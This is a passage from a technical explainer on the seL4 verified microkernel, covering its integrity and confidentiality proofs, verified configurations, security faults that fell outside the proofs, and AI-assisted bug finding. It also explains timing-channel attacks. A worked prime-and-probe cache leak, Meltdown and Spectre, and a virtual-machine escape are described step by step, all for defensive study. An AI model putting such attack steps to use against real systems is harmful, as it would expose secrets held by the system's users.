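- no use of null or misaligned pointers;
- no memory leaks, arithmetic exceptions or undefined behaviour in C;
- no infinite loops, since every system call finishes;
- no system call arguments, however malformed, that make the kernel depart from its specification.

The last item covers more than a safe programming language could. Such a language can stop a kernel from reading past the end of a table, but not from returning the wrong capability from inside the table.

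So far, seL4's record in use is consistent with its correctness proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, through more than 15 years of testing and deployment. The Foundation has an obvious interest in this result, but the code, the proofs and the list of faults are public. *seL4 Proofs* also reports defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, such as start-up code, and in unverified versions of the kernel. The same people wrote the verified and unverified code, so this is decent evidence that the proof accounts for the difference, although the unverified parts also deal with the most awkward hardware.

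### Integrity and availability

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets one program overwrite another. The abstract specification is too long for anyone to rule that out by reading it. The team therefore proved security theorems about the specification, and refinement ensures that these theorems also hold for the C code.

The theorems use a policy, a graph that groups threads and objects under labels and shows what each label may do to the others. A system with thousands of objects may need only a few labels. For example, if thread 1 may send messages to an endpoint, a kind of mailbox, and thread 2 may receive them from it, the policy has three labels, one for each thread and one for the endpoint. An edge marked "send" runs from thread 1 to the endpoint, and an edge marked "receive" runs from thread 2 to the endpoint.

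Let p be the policy, s the state before a kernel call and s′ the state after it. If the capabilities in s give nobody more authority than p allows, two things follow:

- Integrity: every difference between s and s′ is one that p authorises the calling program to make.
- Authority confinement: the capabilities in s′ still give nobody more authority than p allows.

The integrity guarantee covers a single kernel call. Authority confinement ensures that its starting condition still holds for the next call, so the guarantee extends over the whole run. In the example, a message from thread 1 may change thread 2's state by waking it if it was waiting for one. Thread 1 can't modify thread 2's private memory, whatever code it runs or kernel calls it makes.

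The policy must not let any label pass capabilities to a different label, or give the program making the call full control over anything outside its own label. A real system usually has a few programs that break these rules, such as a manager that starts and stops the others. Klein and colleagues apply the theorem only to the untrusted programs and leave the exempt ones for separate verification. The exempt programs resemble the "trusted processes" that Rushby complained about in 1981, and they still belong to the trusted base, though here the policy at least identifies them and their powers.

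Availability means one program can't deny another the memory or processor time it is entitled to. Klein and colleagues derive the memory part from integrity and confidentiality, since isolated programs can't take each other's resources. A more direct reason is seL4's design, which requires each program to supply, from its own share, any additional memory the kernel uses on its behalf.

The proofs don't model how long anything takes, so claims about timing need separate evidence. The researchers analysed the binary with a detailed model of the processor to compute an upper limit on the duration of every system call. They first did this for an Arm design that is now mostly obsolete. Heiser writes that the analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, and that his group has recently redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

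### Confidentiality as noninterference

A breach of integrity is visible in the states before and after a call, because something changed that shouldn't have. To detect a breach of confidentiality, the prover must compare two runs that differ only in the secret. If a program's memory changes from 0 to 1 in a single run, the change alone doesn't show whether the 1 came from another program's secret. Noninterference is the property that what one partition observes does not depend on the secrets of another.

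Write s ~P t if the states s and t look the same to partition P, that is, if they agree on all the memory, registers and kernel data that P may observe. Suppose partition Q is about to run in both. The kernel must satisfy this condition for every P:

*If s ~P t, and also s ~Q t in case the policy lets information flow from Q to P, then s′ ~P t′ after one step.*

Klein and colleagues proved the condition for single steps and extended it to runs of any length. Rushby's 1981 conditions had a similar form but described total isolation, whereas the seL4 policy includes the permitted flows.

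Suppose there are two partitions, Net, which handles network traffic, and Vault, which stores a secret key. The policy lets information flow from Net to Vault but not back. Let s and t be identical except that one bit of the key is 0 in s and 1 in t, so s ~Net t.

When Vault runs, Q is Vault. The policy allows no flow from Vault to Net, so the condition requires Net's view to stay the same in both runs, even if Vault does different things in each. If Vault could write the bit to a page that Net can read, Net's view would differ between s′ and t′, and the condition would fail.

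When Net runs, Q and P are both Net. Everything Net can observe is the same at the start, so every system call it makes must return the same result in both runs. The kernel can't, for example, return an error code that depends on the key.

Net may still send data to Vault, but not through an ordinary seL4 message, because the sender has to wait until the receiver is ready and so learns something about the receiver. A notification can carry a one-way flow because the sender doesn't have to wait.

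Refinement caused an unexpected difficulty, because choices that a specification can safely leave open in a proof of correctness can allow leaks. Suppose a specification allows a variable that Net can read to become either 0 or 1. A program that sets it to the secret bit refines this specification, since both values are permitted, but it leaks the secret. The team had to write a second version of the abstract specification that fixed every choice a partition could notice, and then repair the correctness proof to fit.

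The theorem holds only for systems configured in certain ways. The 2014 version required all interrupts except the timer's to be turned off, so drivers had to check their devices repeatedly. It also required that no partition be able to destroy an object it shared with another. The theorem does not cover timing channels.

All these guarantees also require the system to start in a state that matches the policy. The team wrote a language for describing which program should have which capabilities, and an initialiser that sets up the machine from such a description. By 2014 they had proved that the initialiser, as designed, either produces the described state or halts the system, but they had not yet proved that its C code follows the design.

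### Why partitions needed a fixed schedule

seL4's original scheduler ran the ready thread with the highest priority, whichever partition it belonged to. This is efficient, but it leaks. If Vault has high priority and goes to sleep, Net runs sooner, so Vault can signal by choosing when to sleep. In terms of the theorem, the scheduler affects what every partition observes. If any partition could influence the scheduler, information could flow from that partition to all the others.

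The team therefore changed the kernel to divide time between partitions, which seL4 calls domains, on a fixed schedule. Each domain gets a turn lasting a set number of timer ticks, even if it has nothing to do. Within that turn, its threads compete by priority as before. Nothing that happens in any domain affects the order of the turns. This wastes time, because a busy domain can't use an idle domain's turn.

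Until 2026, developers had to write the schedule in a C file and compile it into the kernel. Changing it meant building a new kernel, so nobody could ship one verified binary to customers who needed different schedules. The schedule also couldn't change while the system was running, although a virtual machine may need long turns while it starts up and short ones afterwards to respond quickly.

Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2025), in *Runtime Domain Schedules*, proposed a modest change. The kernel now has an array of entries, each with a domain and a duration, and an entry of (0, 0) marks the end of a schedule. Such an array might begin:

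(1, 50), (2, 50), (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 5), (0, 0)

If the starting position is 0, domains 1 and 2 alternate in turns of 50 ticks. A program can move the starting position to 3, and the turns then last 5 ticks. To edit the array or switch schedules, the program must hold a special domain capability. The proposal gives the example of an aircraft with one schedule for "wheels up" and another for "wheels down".

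The feature arrived in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 31 March, and Proofcraft (2026) reported in June that both the code and the proof were complete. But the information-flow theorem covers only systems where the domain capability no longer exists or nothing uses it. If the start-up program loads one schedule and then deletes the capability, the old guarantee applies in full. If a controller in the aircraft keeps the capability to switch schedules in flight, it could leak a secret through the timing of the switches, which every domain would detect. The controller is then part of the trusted base, and someone has to check that its decisions don't depend on confidential information.

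The proposal also considered moving the choice of domain out of the kernel, which would suit the microkernel philosophy, but rejected this because isolation would then no longer be a property of seL4.

### Which proofs hold on which processors

Each proof applies to verified configurations, meaning particular combinations of processor, features and build settings. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them, and Proofcraft's work has since overtaken some of the entries. At the end of 2026 the position is:

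| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm 32-bit, hypervisor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arm 64-bit, hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| RISC-V 64-bit | Yes, except fastpath | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel/AMD 64-bit | Yes, without fastpath | No | No | No |
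| RISC-V 64-bit, real-time (MCS) | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Arm 64-bit, real-time (MCS) | In progress | No | No | No |

The full set of proofs in the first row, for 32-bit Arm, applies to only one board, the Sabre Lite, which is also the only board with a verified initialiser. On another 32-bit board in the list, only functional correctness has been proved. The gaps in the Intel and AMD row matter most for ordinary computers and servers, where the correctness proof covers a kernel without its fastest message route and there are no security theorems.

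MCS stands for "mixed criticality systems", in which urgent and less urgent programs share a processor. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100. If the loop had the highest priority, the network driver could miss packets while the loop ran. Under MCS the driver can have the higher priority with a strict budget, say 2 microseconds in every 10, so that it runs promptly but can't monopolize the processor.

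This required changes throughout the kernel. *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the first of the two refinement proofs to January 2022. The second, down to C, was finished in June 2026, although Heiser had predicted in March that it would take until 2027. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) reports that the proofs also uncovered a number of the issues that the July release fixed. Until someone proves the security theorems for MCS, though, a designer has to choose between strict time budgets and proven confidentiality.

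Every proof in the table is for a kernel running on a single processor core. seL4 can run on several cores, but the version in which they share one kernel is unverified. Proofcraft is working on a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 and programs can still use several cores. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, anyone who wants the proofs to apply on an eight-core chip has to leave seven cores idle.

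## Which assumptions have failed beneath verified kernels?

Even on one core of a fully verified board, the seL4 theorems depend on assumptions about the hardware and the unproved code, and some of those assumptions have been false. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation fixed a fault that let a program crash the 32-bit Arm kernel, the version with the most complete proofs. The proofs contained no mistake, but they describe a processor on which that crash can't happen. This is a model gap, a difference between how the hardware or unproved code behaves and how a proof assumes it behaves.

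### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the C-level proofs to apply to a real machine:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm there are about 340 lines of it, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly. The proof covers C, and although other research groups have verified assembly code, nobody has yet combined all these methods in one framework.
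- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. No proof about software can exclude a faulty chip or a cosmic ray that changes a bit of memory.
- The kernel manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) correctly. The TLB is a small store of recently used page-table entries. The proof leaves both out of its picture of memory, because correct management has no effect on the kernel's results.
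- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, brings the kernel into a consistent initial state. The proof starts from that state. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to an executable specification.
- Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself is running. The kernel's own reads and writes also go through page tables, which complicates any model of them. The team therefore worked out the conditions under which memory behaves normally and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle doesn't check that the list of conditions is complete, and the Foundation admits that a person could have missed one.
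- No device other than the processor accesses memory directly, or those that do behave well. What a device does is outside the kernel's code and varies from machine to machine.

On processors without a binary check, users also have to trust the compiler. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, an assumption the seL4 Foundation knows to be false. Its *seL4 releases* lists mitigations for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that leak data through timing, as unverified features. All users rely on Isabelle's checker and the consistency of its logic, though the Foundation considers both much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about hardware and low-level code.

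The boot code and the assembly total about 1,540 lines, so at 1 to 3 faults per 1,000 lines they would contain two to five faults. That estimate is probably too low, because it counts only mistakes in existing lines. In two of the faults described below, the programmers left out something the hardware required, a check in one case and a register in the other.

### Direct memory access

Fast devices such as network cards and disks usually use direct memory access (DMA), writing to memory without passing each byte through the processor. The driver puts a physical address and a length into the device's registers, and the device copies the data to that address. The processor's page tables don't restrict these writes, because the processor applies the tables only to its own memory accesses.

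Suppose an attacker takes over a network driver that runs as an ordinary process on seL4. The driver has no capability for kernel memory, so the processor would stop it from writing there. But if nothing restricts which memory the network card can access, the driver can corrupt the kernel by having the card write there instead. This doesn't contradict the integrity theorem, which covers only what the processor does.

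Moving drivers out of the kernel protects it less if a driver can still access kernel memory through its device's DMA. Rushby's 1981 kernel avoided this problem because its designers banned DMA, which few modern machines could do without.

One remedy is to verify the driver, which the seL4 Foundation says developers "can and must" do for DMA devices if the proofs are to carry over to the whole system. Another is to use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that applies page tables to devices' memory accesses. A compromised driver can then reach only the memory that its device may use, but the IOMMU and the code that programs it become part of the trusted base.

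Even without DMA, a driver can halt the system on some architectures by writing to a read-only device register. The Foundation proposes verifying any driver with access to such registers, or putting a verified component in front of it to filter its writes.

None of the security faults in seL4's release notes from 2024 to mid-2026 involved DMA. This is weak evidence that the assumption about DMA is safe, because when a driver misdirects its device, the fault is in the driver and wouldn't normally appear in the kernel's release notes.

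### Seven security faults

Some of the seL4 Foundation's release notes have a separate section for security-relevant fixes. *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists three, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) lists one, and the July 2026 notes for version 16.0.0 list three more. The March 2026 notes for version 15.0.0 have no such section.

| Fault | Fixed in | Where it lay | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
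| Cache maintenance on an unmapped page, 32-bit Arm | 16.0.0 | Verified configuration, fault in an assumption | Critical: crash |
| Register not saved between guests, Arm hypervisor | 16.0.0 | Verified configuration, fault in an assumption | Medium |
| Cleared memory not written through to RAM, Arm | 13.0.0 | Verified configuration, fault in an assumption | Medium |
| Virtual-machine escape, 64-bit Intel/AMD | 16.0.0 | Unverified configuration | Critical: full control |
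| Wrong records of virtual processors, Intel/AMD | 14.0.0 | Unverified configuration | Critical: crash |
| Null pointer, multicore Arm hypervisor | 13.0.0 | Unverified configuration | Critical: crash |
| Cache maintenance on a read-only page, 64-bit Arm without hypervisor | 13.0.0 | Unverified configuration | Critical: crash |

Including the third fault here is a judgement. The notes describe it as affecting Arm platforms with a certain cache design and don't mention verification status, but the fault is in cache management, which the proofs assume to be correct.

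Four of the five critical faults were in unverified configurations. We would expect this if proof helps, but seven faults are too few to draw a statistical conclusion, and developers test some of the unverified configurations less. The Foundation described the multicore Arm hypervisor as "not thoroughly tested".

### Cache management

When a processor writes data, the new value may stay in its cache before it reaches main memory. A device that reads memory directly would then get the old value. So before starting a transfer, a driver asks for cache maintenance, which here means writing the cached data to memory. On 32-bit Arm, only privileged code can do this, so the driver has to make a system call. The driver identifies the memory by a capability for a frame, which is a block of physical memory at least one page in size.

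The crash that the seL4 Foundation fixed in July 2026 came about as follows:

1. A program maps a frame into an address space. The frame's capability records the address.
2. The program removes the page table on which that mapping depends. The address now leads nowhere, but the capability still records it and is therefore stale.
3. The program requests cache maintenance on the frame. The kernel runs the cache instruction on the recorded address without checking that the frame is still there.
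4. The processor can't translate the address, so it raises a fault. This happens in the middle of kernel code, and the whole system crashes.

Every earlier version of the 32-bit Arm kernel had this fault, unless it ran in hypervisor mode. To trigger it, a program needs the authority to map frames and page tables. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building systems from components chosen in advance, don't give those components that authority. But a component that holds untyped memory could create threads with enough capabilities to cause the crash.

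In the formal model, cache maintenance doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, this is true if the kernel uses these operations correctly, and here it did not. The assembly instruction itself was fine, but the kernel didn't first check that the address was valid. The proof didn't require this check because the model had no rule about when the instruction is safe. With such a rule, the proof would have failed at every call where the kernel hadn't established that the address was valid.

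The developers had fixed a similar fault two years earlier, in version 13.0.0. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel crashed when it ran a cache instruction on a page that the program could not write to. Indan Zupancic, a seL4 developer, explained on the seL4 mailing list in November 2024 that seL4 had been "more permissive than the actual hardware". The release notes correctly stated that 32-bit kernels didn't have that fault, but those kernels had the other one until 2026. This similar violation of the hardware rule remained in the best-verified kernel after the earlier fix because nobody had added the rule to the model and rerun the proofs.

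The remaining cache fault could expose old data. Before the kernel reuses memory for a new object, it fills the memory with zeros. On some Arm processors, the kernel wrote the zeros back only as far as the "point of unification", the level at which a processor core's instruction and data caches meet, so main memory could still hold the old data. A program that mapped the same frame as uncached would bypass the caches and could read that data. The seL4 Foundation considered this unlikely to be exploitable in a real system, since designers already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries and any leak would stay within one domain. The fault had been present since version 4.0.0.

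### Registers missing from the context switch

A hypervisor has more registers to save at each switch than an ordinary kernel. On Arm processors, ordinary programs run at privilege level EL0, operating systems at EL1 and hypervisors at EL2. When seL4 runs as a hypervisor, the operating systems in its virtual machines run at EL1 and use registers that ordinary programs can't touch. The kernel has to switch those registers too, so its programmers need a complete list of them.

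PAR_EL1 was missing from the list. An operating system can ask the processor which physical address a given virtual address leads to, and the processor leaves the answer in this register. With two guests, A and B, the fault works like this:

1. Guest A's operating system requests a translation, and the answer goes into PAR_EL1.
2. Before A reads the answer, seL4 switches to guest B. It saves A's other registers and leaves PAR_EL1 as it is.
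3. B's operating system puts its own value in PAR_EL1.
4. seL4 switches back to A, which reads B's value as if it were the answer to its own request.

On 64-bit Arm, the kernel could also overwrite the register while handling a fault in a guest. The seL4 Foundation rates the problem as a limited compromise of integrity. It affects only one register and only guest operating systems, and the timing has to be right. The Foundation also calls it a leak, and B could presumably read whatever A had left in the register.

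Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025, about fifteen months before the fix. Until then, one guest could change another's register on a kernel with an integrity theorem. The theorem assumes that context switching works, but it didn't work for this register.

The list had other mistakes besides PAR_EL1. According to the seL4 Foundation, kernels before version 14.0.0 failed to save a timer control register, CNTKCTL, on 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode. Version 16.0.0 also removed ISR_EL1 from the list, because it is read-only and no kernel can restore it. To get the list right, someone has to read the processor manual carefully for each new generation of processors.

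Two further faults fixed in version 14.0.0 came from saving registers at the wrong moment. In one, the kernel saved a guest's CPACR register, which controls access to the floating-point unit, and then changed the live register to grant access. If the kernel next switched to another guest, it saved the register again. The first guest's stored copy then contained the kernel's setting, so that guest gained access to the floating-point unit.

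In the other case, the kernel could undo changes that the program managing a virtual machine had made to that machine's timer registers. Alison Felizzi found this fault, and Ryan Barry found it independently during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm, which establish a stronger property than functional correctness. The functional correctness proof for that configuration, completed in April 2024, did not expose it. Either the specification described the same unwanted behaviour as the code, or access to the registers was among the hardware operations that the proof assumes are correct.

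### Faults in unverified configurations

The worst fault in the table is the virtual-machine escape on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. Each virtual machine on seL4 has a monitor, an ordinary program that manages it and asks the kernel to run it. The kernel then loads the guest's state and tells the processor to enter the virtual machine. If the entry fails, the kernel has to recover. The seL4 Foundation found that a malicious monitor and guest could together make the kernel jump to an address of their choice during this recovery and run any code in kernel mode.

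The Foundation rates both this and the 32-bit Arm cache crash as critical, but the consequences are very different. A crash stops every program on the machine, which could be disastrous in an aircraft, but it doesn't reveal or alter data. An attacker who runs code in the kernel can read and change everything in every partition, possibly without anyone noticing.

The guest can escape only if the monitor is also malicious or the guest takes over the monitor first. The fault affected versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0. Version 13.0.0 was the first to support 64-bit virtual machines on these processors, so the fault probably came with that feature.

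A proof for this configuration might not have excluded the escape. The fault was in a routine called restore_vmx(), and the same release notes mention a correction to its "register clobber declarations", which programmers write for assembly code embedded in C. At least part of the routine is therefore assembly, and a proof of the C code would have assumed that part to be correct. A proof might also have missed the 64-bit Arm crash from cache maintenance on a read-only page, because even the verified configurations assume that cache operations are correct.

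A proof would more clearly have caught the other two faults. In one, the kernel used a null pointer when a program sent an interrupt to a virtual processor that no thread was using. Functional correctness rules out null pointers, and Zupancic wrote on the seL4 mailing list that verification would have found this fault if it had affected more than multicore Arm systems. In the other, the kernel kept incorrect records of virtual processors on Intel and AMD machines, so a program could crash the system by creating several virtual processors from one block of memory. The invariants in the seL4 proofs exist largely to keep such records consistent.

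Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality reported and fixed the fault in the records. Neutrality is building a cloud hosting platform on seL4, which is more exposed to this type of fault than a static embedded system. The seL4 Foundation notes that components in static systems generally lack the capabilities needed to trigger it, while object allocators in dynamic systems commonly have them. A designer can limit the danger by giving those capabilities only to a few trusted allocators.

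On the mailing list, Zupancic argued that customers usually understand their own systems well enough to know whether a fault affects them. Hugo V.C., a security researcher, strongly disagreed. In his experience, even a program's developers often misjudge what a memory fault makes possible, and some patches fail for that reason. He pointed out that almost no real system consists entirely of verified code, and wanted someone to study how faults in unverified code interact with verified code. Later evidence supports this second point, since both 2026 faults in verified configurations occurred where verified code interacted with hardware whose behaviour was assumed in the proof.

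### The audits of 2026

Version 16.0.0 was partly an attempt to validate the assumptions. The next release, 17.0.0, went further. It came out between late August and early December 2026, after an audit of the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, along with fixes to unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. Its announcement mentions security-relevant changes and recommends upgrading, but doesn't give the number of faults, their severities or the affected configurations.

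The announcement therefore confirms little more than that the unproved parts still contained security-relevant faults after the July fixes. It mentions no fault in proved code, but this would be stronger evidence of that code's security if the auditors had not concentrated on everything else.

People had found weaknesses of this sort before by reading the code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noticed that seL4 used the same instructions to lock TLB entries on two Arm processors, the Cortex-A8 and the Cortex-A9, although Arm documents those instructions only for the A8. As far as the developers could tell, the instructions had no effect on the boards concerned, so nothing had gone wrong. The seL4 Foundation removed the A9 locking code in seL4 13.0.0.

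The same release removed user programs' access to the RISC-V core-local interrupt controller, whose registers the kernel depends on for timer interrupts. The notes list this as an ordinary change, but a program that held a capability for those registers could presumably have interfered with the kernel's timer, so the count of seven security faults may be too low.

### Do any of these faults contradict a theorem?

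No known fault contradicts the functional correctness theorem. A contradiction would require the proved C code to do something the specification forbids on a machine that satisfies all the assumptions. The faults in the release notes either occurred in unverified configurations, which the theorem does not cover, or depended on a false assumption.

The uncleared memory case comes closest. The seL4 Foundation wrote that it "breaks functional correctness in the sense that" a cleared frame may still show old data when a program bypasses the cache. The specification requires the memory to be clear. The kernel meets this requirement in the proof's model, which has only one copy of each byte, but a real processor can have two copies, and the kernel cleared only one of them.

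Cache management is on the published list of assumptions, and so is assembly code for direct hardware access, which plausibly covers the registers. The developers therefore don't seem to have chosen these assumptions after each fault. If they had, they could blame an assumption for any fault, and their record of no defects in verified code wouldn't mean much. They could not blame a listed assumption for a buffer overflow or a forged capability in the proved C code, and nobody has reported either.

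The sceptic has a point about how people might read the record. In the 32-bit Arm crash, the kernel lacked a check it should have made before an assumed operation. "No functional correctness defects in verified code" is still accurate, because the code did what the specification allowed. But users take the proof to promise, among other things, that no system call can crash the kernel, and on real 32-bit Arm processors that was false in every version until July 2026. Checking the binary against the C code didn't help, because the binary was a faithful translation of C code that lacked the check.

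### Compilers, firmware and roots of trust

Every kernel, verified or not, depends on a compiler, the firmware that starts the machine and the chip it runs on. In 2026, AI systems made it much cheaper to look for faults in all three.

On RISC-V, GCC 14.2 mistranslated seL4_Yield, the call a program uses to give up the processor, and the seL4 Foundation included a workaround in seL4 16.0.0. The binary check of the RISC-V kernel doesn't cover seL4_Yield because it is in the library that programs use to make kernel calls.

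LLVM, the other major open-source compiler project, also has many faults. In *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, describes spending more than $10,000 in an afternoon running AI agents over compiler code. They found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, though some may be false alarms or trivial. Many were miscompiles, in which the compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. Days later, after trying a newer model, Lebar estimated that each more serious bug cost perhaps a fifth as much to find, with a very large margin of error. Such faults are a direct concern for seL4 on 64-bit Arm and on Intel and AMD processors, where nobody has verified the binary.

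Firmware loads the kernel, so an attacker with full control of the firmware can load a modified kernel to which the proofs don't apply. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware is based. Anthropic's researchers found the flaw with an internal AI model and helped to patch it, but they warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Many of the small boards that run seL4 boot with other firmware, so this case matters more for verified kernels in data centres.

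Chip designers try to protect the start of this process with a root of trust, a small block of hardware and firmware that checks or records the first code a machine runs. Caliptra is an open-source root-of-trust design for data-centre chips. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in Caliptra, the Rust compiler, macOS and the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. Caliptra's developers write its firmware in Rust, so a fault in the compiler could in principle affect the root of trust, though nothing connects these particular bugs.

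All four were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic's researchers also tested how well AI can find such bugs, using 21 known ones from the SQLite database and three open-source libraries for images or data compression. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the faulty source code and had to produce an input that gave a different result on the corrected version. The researchers ran each method three times per bug, both with and without telling the model which rule the code broke.

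| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| AI writes an informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing (running many generated inputs) | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

In a fourth method, the model directed a symbolic execution engine, which explores a program's paths with variables in place of concrete values. This method found nothing without the rules. With them, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the source code, but the engine confirmed only two. Newer models did better at code review without the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

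These bugs were in ordinary data-processing code, where a wrong output is easy to detect. Hardware faults such as a missing register are harder to demonstrate, so the figures may not carry over to the code beneath a kernel. Still, the difference between the two columns suggests that seL4's written assumptions help people audit the unproved code. *What the Proofs Assume* reports that the proofs state the machine-interface assumptions in formal logic, so an auditor, human or AI, can look for places where the kernel or the processor violates each one. This is harder when the assumption is as broad as "context switching works" and the auditor has to know that PAR_EL1 exists.

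## Why do timing channels escape the proofs, and can they be closed?

The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, because its hardware model has neither a cache nor a clock. On a real processor, two programs that share no memory and exchange no messages can still communicate by slowing each other down.

### A leak through the cache

Take Net and Vault, the partitions from the noninterference example, where no information may flow from Vault to Net. They take turns on one processor core, whose cache has eight lines, each with room for one small block of memory. A read takes 4 cycles if the block is in the cache (a hit) and 100 if the processor has to fetch it from main memory (a miss). An attacker has code in both partitions and wants to send the number 5 from Vault to Net:

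1. In its turn, Net reads eight blocks of its own memory, one for each line, so the cache is full of Net's data.
2. In the next turn, Vault reads five blocks of its own memory, because the secret is 5. Each one displaces a block of Net's.
3. Net reads its eight blocks again and times itself. Three hits and five misses take 3 × 4 + 5 × 100 = 512 cycles. If Vault had read nothing, eight hits would have taken 32.

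Each displaced block adds 96 cycles, so Net divides the extra 480 cycles by 96 and gets 5. This attack is called "prime and probe". Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues ran it on CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core, in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022). The data cache leaked 1.6 bits per round. With one-millisecond turns, that rate is enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in a third of a second.

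The attack can also work without help from inside Vault. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a known attack on GnuPG, an encryption program. While GnuPG decrypted a file on one core, a spy program on another core probed a cache the cores shared. The spy could detect each call to GnuPG's squaring function. The gaps between the calls revealed the private key, with a long gap for each 1 and a short gap for each 0.

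### Why the theorem stays true

The noninterference theorem compares two runs that differ only in Vault's secret and requires Net's view to be the same in both. In the model, that view consists of memory, registers and kernel data. Vault changes none of these by reading its own memory, whether it reads five blocks or none. The condition therefore holds, because Net gets the same values in both runs when it reads its blocks again. Only the time those reads take is different, 512 cycles in one run and 32 in the other, and the model has no variable for time.

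seL4's fixed schedule doesn't help either. It determines when Net's turn starts and ends, but not how much Net gets done in it. Even without a clock, Net could count how many reads it completes per turn.

The model omits timing because the instruction set does. An instruction set specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes, so that manufacturers can redesign caches and other speed-ups without breaking old programs. Many of those speed-ups store traces of whatever ran before. The branch predictor, for example, uses earlier branches to guess which way a program will go at an "if". On the CVA6 processor, it leaked about 4 bits per round, more than the data cache.

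### Fuzzy time

Digital's VAX security kernel used imprecise clocks as an early defence against timing channels, a technique Wei-Ming Hu published in 1991 as "fuzzy time".

Noise slows a timing channel but doesn't close it. Suppose the fuzzy clock adds a random error with a standard deviation of 960 cycles, ten times the effect of one displaced block. If the attacker repeats the measurement n times and takes the average, the error shrinks to 960/√n. After 10,000 rounds it is below 10 cycles, and Net can read the number again. At 2 milliseconds a round, that takes 20 seconds for each 3-bit number, or about half an hour for a 256-bit key. The delay is an obstacle to stealing a large database, but not to stealing a key that stays in use for years.

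Ge and colleagues note that a system could in principle deny programs any access to real time, but they consider this infeasible except in extremely constrained settings.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Until 2018, a designer could hope to avoid covert channels by giving access to the secret only to code that would not deliberately leak it. Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that researchers disclosed that January, undermined this hope.

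Both exploit the way modern processors work ahead. At a branch, the processor guesses the outcome and executes the likely instructions before it knows whether they should run. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any blocks it fetched stay in the cache.

In Meltdown, a program tries to read a kernel address that its page table forbids. On affected processors, the next instructions can briefly use the forbidden value before the permission check stops them. The attacker writes those instructions to fetch a memory block whose position depends on the value, then times reads to find out which block is in the cache. In Spectre, the attacker trains the branch predictor so that the processor guesses wrongly while running another program. That program's own instructions then fetch a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache. This can happen even when the victim's code is correct,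 so an honest program in Vault can end up sending signals to Net.

Version 9.0.0 of seL4 (2018), released in April 2018, added mitigations for Meltdown and Spectre on Intel and AMD processors. Against Meltdown, the kernel removes its own memory from the page tables while a user program runs, except for a small region needed to enter the kernel. Developers can turn this off for processors that aren't vulnerable. Against Spectre, the default setting protects only the kernel and, according to the release notes, doesn't stop user processes from exploiting each other. To prevent that, developers have to enable two further options, which clear parts of the branch-prediction hardware at each context switch. None of these measures would stop the prime-and-probe attack on the data cache.

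### Time protection

Timing channels arise because programs share hardware that stores traces of earlier activity. To address this, Ge and colleagues argued that an operating system should provide "time protection" just as it provides memory protection, and built it into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel has to divide each shared resource between domains or reset it whenever the processor switches domains.

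"Colouring" can divide a large cache between programs. The processor uses a block's physical address to decide where in the cache the block may go. In a large cache, some of the address bits it uses belong to the page number, so whoever allocates pages also controls which part of the cache each program uses. A cache of size S, with pages of size P and w lines in which any given block may go, has S/(w × P) colours. Ge and colleagues' Arm board had a 1,024 KiB second-level cache with w = 16, so 4 KiB pages give 1,024/(16 × 4) = 16 colours. If Net gets only pages of the first eight colours and Vault only pages of the other eight, neither can displace the other's blocks.

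The first-level data cache of the Intel machine has 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour, so colouring can't divide it. The kernel must flush it at every domain switch, along with the other state inside the core, such as the branch predictor and the TLB.

The kernel is another shared resource, since every system call brings some of its code into the cache. To test this, Ge and colleagues coloured the memory of two programs but let them share one kernel. The sender encoded a number from 0 to 3 by making one of three system calls or none, and the receiver checked which kernel code had displaced its data. On the Intel machine this leaked 395 bits per second. To reduce the leak, they let the first user program clone the kernel, so that each domain has its own copy in memory of its own colours. This cut the leak from 0.79 bits per round to 0.0006.

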